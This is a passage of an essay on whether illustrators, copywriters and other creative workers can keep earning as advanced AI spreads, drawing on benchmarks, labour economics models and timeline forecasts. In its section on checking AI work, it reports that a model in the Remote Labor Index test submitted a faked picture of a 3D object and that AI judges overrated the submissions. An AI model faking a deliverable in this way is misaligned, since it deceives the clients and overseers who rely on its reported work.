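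The most common error in forecasts on this subject is to predict a total when the question is about people already in the occupation. A total can also be nearly right by luck. Wyatt found that the bureau's forecast of the 2006 labour force was only 1.7 percent too low because it had assumed too small a population and too high a share of people working or looking for work, and these two larger errors partly cancelled out.

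Even an accurate forecast of total employment leaves out much of what a worker needs to know. The bureau now expects the number of desktop publishers to fall by about 700 between 2025 and 2035, with about 300 openings a year to replace people who leave. Those figures imply roughly 3,700 departures over the decade from an occupation that had 4,600 people in 2025, although some of those who leave will have joined after that. The projection doesn't show how many will retire, move to better jobs or be laid off.

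## Whether the earlier routes of adjustment stay open under advanced AI

Creative workers who kept an income after a new machine arrived usually did so by one of five routes, each of which worked only under certain conditions. Advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most of the work people do at a computer, could change several of those conditions at once.

| Route | Earlier example | Condition |
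|---|---|---|
| Moving to tasks the tool couldn't do | Stock photographers who took on assignments | Those tasks stay out of the tool's reach long enough to repay the effort of learning them |
| Operating the tool | Film strippers who learned page-layout software | The tool needs a skilled operator, and clients don't use it themselves |
| Growth in demand | Weavers after the power loom | Buyers want much more, and the extra output still takes human labour |
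| Owning rights or a contract | New York printers with lifetime jobs | The worker has something the employer needs or can't cancel |
| Slow attrition | Composing-room staff at the Los Angeles Times | Jobs disappear no faster than people retire or leave |

### Tasks AI can't yet do

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests AI models on its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reported that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Someone would still have had to find and fix the mistakes, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of the work was finished. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow, but it made a graphic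 cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models in November, and again none met the standard for an employee. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are failures of judgement, which is most of what art directors and commissioning editors are paid for.

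But such gaps may close quickly. When Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job in February 2026, AI failed every task. The best average score on the test rose from 65 percent in October to 82 percent in November, when Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1. Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and staff had begun giving it to AI.

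Paid creative work shows a similar trend from a lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as graphic design, animation, audio and architecture, and judges compare the AI's work with what a professional delivered. The best model's success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). Part of that rise came from a better set-up, which clients can also use. The Decoder reports that the models had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would.

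Five projects in six still failed. Professionals had charged an average of about $600 for these projects, while the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each, according to figures in iFeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026). At that limit, each acceptable result cost about $930, counting failed attempts, so hiring a professional would have been cheaper. That advantage could disappear soon. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling by a factor of 13 a year, which would cut the $930 to about $72 in a year even if the success rate didn't improve.

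Taste may not protect creative workers permanently either. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had derived from their own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists about which ideas were good, but a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Design clients also accept and reject work all the time, and a company with enough of those decisions could try the same training, though the result may not carry over from science to illustration.

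Published claims about what AI can't do have tended to go out of date. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. Most no longer held, or had become much weaker, within 15 months. That is short compared with the time people need to change careers, though it isn't an estimate of how long a worker's advantage will last, because not all of the findings were about the models' weaknesses.

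Suppose an illustrator spends six months and $12,000, counting lost income, learning to direct animation, and then earns $1,000 a month more than before. She needs a year at the higher income to recover the cost. If AI can do the new work 15 months after she enrolls, she will have earned the higher income for only nine months and be $3,000 worse off. The film strippers who retrained in 1995 took a similar risk, but the software they learned improved more slowly.

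Some gaps in AI's abilities lie outside computer work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest model "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this definition excludes dealing with other people and the physical world, and that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. A wedding photographer does more work with people and in the physical world than a stock illustrator does.

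### Who gains when the tasks in a job change

Even if useful human tasks remain, the people now in the job may not be the right ones to do them. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, built a model to estimate who gains and who loses when AI takes over part of an occupation. Each job is a bundle of tasks, and each worker has a separate level of skill at every task. The logarithm of a worker's wage is, leaving out chance variation,

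w = μ + A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … 

where μ is a term shared by everyone in the occupation, each A is the share of working time a task takes, and each s is the worker's skill at it. When a machine takes over a task, workers spend the freed time on the remaining tasks in proportion to their old shares.

In an invented example, illustrators spend 40 percent of their time drawing, 30 percent dealing with clients and 30 percent planning pictures. Once AI does the drawing, they spend half their time on clients and half on planning.

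| | Illustrator who excels at drawing | Illustrator who excels with clients |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at drawing | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Skill with clients | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Skill at planning | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Skill part of log wage before | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Skill part of log wage after | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Change in pay | −27% | +22% |

The two earned almost the same before, and an exposure score for illustrators would be the same for both. The example leaves out changes in μ, which also changes with the price of pictures and the productivity of the machine.

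To estimate real workers' skills, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 descriptions of job tasks into 38 types and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on them. They combined these estimates with the job histories and wages of Americans in a long-running survey. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, they can infer her coding skill from her wage as an engineer and use her wage as an economist to help infer her writing skill. The resulting model reproduces the growing wage premium for social skills that other economists found after earlier waves of computerization, which is some reason to take it seriously.

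Freund and Mann then supposed that language models automate part of each task, mostly in processing information. In this scenario, moderate exposure raised wages on average and high exposure lowered them. Social skills became more valuable and analytical skills less so, and low earners gained slightly more than high earners. They present these results as what would happen if AI automated those tasks, not as a forecast that it will.

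The options for workers who lose out look worse in the newer results. In Freund and Mann's August 2025 version, people who had chosen an office job because they excelled at processing records left it and took large pay cuts. In their June 2026 slides, the biggest gains and losses are both among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who lose are "trapped", because AI has also lowered what they could earn in the other jobs they would be likely to take. A copywriter considering a move into public relations has this problem.

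Outsiders often do well. In the 2025 version, the largest gains went to people who moved into an exposed occupation after AI had removed a task they were bad at. Similarly, newcomers made most of the AI pictures on Pixiv, though few seem to have done it for money.

Freund and Mann find that low earners gain more, while the Swedish registers show that the lowest-paid workers lost most. Both can be true because the Swedish economists ranked people within their own occupations, whereas Freund and Mann rank everyone by wage. A poorly paid illustrator could lose even if cleaners and cooks gain. Freund and Mann's model also assumes that workers always have a job, so it leaves out unemployment, which hurt the lowest-paid Swedes.

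The calculation also works only if some tasks remain. If AI took over every task in the example, the illustrator would have none to divide their time between, and their special skills would be worth nothing in that occupation.

### Operating the tool

An established worker can make a living by operating a new tool while it is hard to use. Desktop publishers did this until designers found the software easy enough to use themselves. AI image generators take requests in ordinary language, so a client can type the request herself instead of hiring an operator.

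The better hope for incumbents is to run larger projects in which AI does much of the work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance site Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients were also asking for AI in more kinds of projects and combining tasks in new ways. Both companies benefit from favorable findings, and the larger budgets don't show that former copywriters are being hired, since AI-related projects also include work such as building a chatbot for a bank.

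For now, someone still has to check AI's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers the July test of the Remote Labor Index, in which AI judges overrated the newer models' work by a factor of about two and a half to three, according to iFeng's account. One model had submitted a faked picture of a 3D object, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape. It would be worth paying a skilled operator to prevent that kind of mistake.

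But the critic agent in the same test already did part of an art director's job by checking each piece against the brief and sending it back for changes. If AI critics improve as fast as the agents they supervise, the operator's job will shrink like the work below it. Operators would then have to find yet another role, as the Los Angeles printers did when computers took over paste-up.

### Growth in demand

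More demand saves jobs only when making more of the product takes more human work. Under the demand formula with an elasticity of 1.5, a tool that cuts both the labour and the price of a picture by 90 percent would more than triple the number of jobs. If the next version of the tool also does the remaining tenth of the work, the number of jobs falls to zero, no matter how many pictures clients buy.

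The tripling isn't very plausible in any case, since clients would have to buy about 32 times as many pictures. Even if they did, people might not make them. On the stock-image site, AI greatly increased overall sales, but sales of human-made pictures fell. Workers would also have to compete with a very large supply of machine labour for any extra business. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

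Demand is a safer route where buyers want a person to do the work. If AI makes other things cheap, people could plausibly spend more of their money on concerts, portraits and plays, which would help a pit violinist more than a composer of library music. But this depends on audiences getting richer as well as products getting cheaper, and it would help copywriters less because their customers mostly don't mind who wrote the text.

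### Rights and contracts

A contract can protect someone whose skills no longer have much market value. The New York printers needed only an employer that stayed in business and couldn't easily get out of its promise. American screenwriters and actors have won partial protection against AI, but producers can get around it by using invented performers or working outside the union.

Advanced AI could weaken this bargaining power as photocomposition did in 1974, when managers at the Daily News published without their printers. A union can demand a guarantee when it is able to stop production. If a studio can finish a series with AI during a strike, the union has less to offer in exchange, so workers are likely to get better terms if they negotiate before the employer can do without them.

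Copyright gives a worker something to sell even when nobody needs her labour, but a model is trained on so many works that each is worth little to the developer. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Authors often had to share this money with their publishers, and for most it would replace a few weeks' income at best. Creators with a well-known character or voice have more bargaining power, because a company that wants that character or voice can't get it elsewhere.

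### How speed changes attrition

Attrition is the least painful route for existing workers, but it depends almost entirely on how much time is available. If 4 percent of workers leave an occupation each year and employers hire nobody, the occupation shrinks by 56 percent in 20 years but by only 11.5 percent in three. The table starts with 100 workers and removes 60 of the jobs over different periods.

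| Years taken to cut 60 jobs | Workers left after ordinary departures | Forced out | Forced out if 8 percent leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88.5 | 48.5 | 37.9 |
| 5 | 81.5 | 41.5 | 25.9 |
| 10 | 66.5 | 26.5 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 4.2 | 0 |

The same loss of jobs forces out about 4% of incumbents if it happens over 20 years, and nearly half if it happens over three. In occupations with high turnover, such as operating a photo machine in a drugstore, ten years is almost enough time for the jobs to disappear without forcing anyone out.

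Even the 20-year figure may be too optimistic. It depends on employers foreseeing the decline and not hiring from the start, but desktop publishing shows that official forecasters can miss such a decline. It also depends on ordinary departures, many of which are moves to better jobs elsewhere. If AI removes those jobs and the departure rate falls from 4 to 2 percent, employers have to force out 27 incumbents over the 20 years instead of four.

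American employers still seem to be using this route. Up to June 2026, firms cut young workers' employment in exposed occupations mostly by hiring fewer of them. But freelancers have no employer to spread the loss over time. If clients buy 60 percent less work over three years, every illustrator may be competing for what remains.

### Whether there are jobs to move to

A forced exit does less damage if the worker can find another good job. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scores 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of the US workforce, on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. According to Brookings, the score reflects workers' savings, their age, how easily their skills transfer, and the density of their local labour market.

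Highly exposed occupations tended to score well on capacity to adapt. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million, or 71 percent, work in occupations that scored above the median. That is good news if AI mainly threatens well-paid professionals with savings, but the other 10.6 million work in occupations with less capacity to adapt.

This measure fits creative occupations poorly. Designers, editors and producers often live in large cities with many employers, which should help them. Photographers are fairly young, and some writers can move into marketing. But freelancers' incomes are irregular, so savings are likely to vary widely among people with the same job title. The index gives every worker in an occupation the same score, so it can't distinguish an established designer with a paid-off house from one who rents a room and has two clients.

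Its treatment of skills is a larger problem under advanced AI. A copywriter's skills transfer well to marketing and public relations because those jobs involve similar tasks, but AI that can write copy can probably do many of those tasks too. Savings would still give her time to look for another job, but that helps only if there is one to find.

### The case that new work will absorb people

Optimistic economists can point to two centuries in which machines removed enormous amounts of labour without leaving most people idle. Bessen found that machines almost never removed whole occupations. David Autor and three colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. Few people in 1940 could have described those jobs, so our inability to name the jobs of 2045 is weak evidence that there won't be any.

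They can also appeal to comparative advantage. If AI is better than people at everything, but computing power is limited, its owners will use it where it earns most, perhaps in drug research, and leave people the work that isn't worth the computing power. Import AI treats the July freelance results as a contest between what AI can do and people's remaining comparative advantage.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) analyses an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He calls work a bottleneck if growth can't continue without it, and supplementary otherwise. In his model, as computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) summarises the idea by saying that most human work isn't important enough to replace. Illustrating children's books is plausibly supplementary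 work.

An illustrator who keeps such work may still not be well paid for it. In Restrepo's model, wages converge on the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the worker's output. If reproducing a day's illustrations takes computing power that could earn $40 elsewhere, a client who doesn't care who made them has no reason to pay an illustrator more than about $40. If it takes computing power worth $400, she can earn $400. Human work stays highly priced only where it is expensive for a machine to copy or where buyers insist on a person.

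Labour's share of national income meanwhile falls toward zero. This can happen without wages falling. If output grew a hundredfold while total wages stayed the same, a labour share of 60 percent would become 0.6 percent. But nearly all the growth would go to the owners of computing power, so it would matter a great deal whether creative workers owned any. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) stress in their reply, *Discussion*, that these predictions concern a world with both AGI and abundant computing resources. The predictions describe where the economy ends up, and a worker could lose her job long before then.

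In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which machines take over the simplest tasks first and then move on to more complex ones. Wages can keep rising if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do. If there is a limit to the complexity of human work and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before that point if automation releases workers faster than new investment can make use of them.

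The two sides disagree mostly about how quickly AI will be able to learn new occupations. Earlier machines did one kind of work, so a displaced weaver or typesetter could move to work the machine couldn't do, and no machine could do new occupations when they first appeared. AI that learns a new occupation about as quickly as people do would remove that advantage. The historical evidence is strong, but all of it concerns narrower tools, and the models of AGI assume the ability that is in dispute. Most freelance projects are still beyond AI and experienced staff are still in work, so the optimists' account fits the facts better for the next few years. It becomes less reliable as AI becomes able to do more computer work from beginning to end.

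### When this could happen

Forecasts made in 2026 for very capable AI differ by about two decades. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November that he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before much of this year's progress.

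These milestones differ, and none of them is the date on which a publisher stops hiring illustrators, but the spread of dates makes a large difference to incumbents. Suppose that 60 percent of an occupation's jobs disappear between 2026 and the forecast date, and that 4 percent of workers leave each year without being replaced. If the date is 2030, employers have to force out 45 of every 100 incumbents. If it is 2040, they have to force out 16, and if it is 2050, attrition alone would account for all the losses. A forecaster who is sure how many jobs will remain but unsure of the date can't tell a 40-year-old illustrator whether she will be forced out.

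### What a usable forecast should specify

A forecast that AI will cut illustration jobs by 60 percent could come true through many retirements or many bankruptcies. To be useful to someone in the trade, a forecast has to track a specific group of people over time. It might cover everyone in the United States who earned most of their income from illustration in 2025, and estimate how many will still do so in 2031, how many will have moved to better or worse work, and how many will have no work. Newcomers need a separate estimate because employers can keep their experienced staff and stop hiring beginners.

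The forecaster should also list the tasks she expects AI to do by then at a quality clients accept. Epoch's method of checking finished work against an employee's standard is a better basis for this list than an exposure score, and repeating the check every few months would show whether the forecast was too early or too late. She also has to make the speed of change explicit by estimating the amount of paid human work for each year and stating the rate at which she assumes workers will leave for ordinary reasons.

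For demand, she needs to estimate how many more pictures clients will buy at the lower price and how many hours of human work each extra picture will take. If she left out the hours, she would forecast more jobs for illustrators just because clients were buying more AI pictures.

Finally, the forecaster should name the destination jobs and apply the same assumptions about AI to them. If she expects illustrators to become art directors, she should estimate how many art directors studios will need in 2031, who else will be applying, and how that estimate changes if AI can also direct the pictures.
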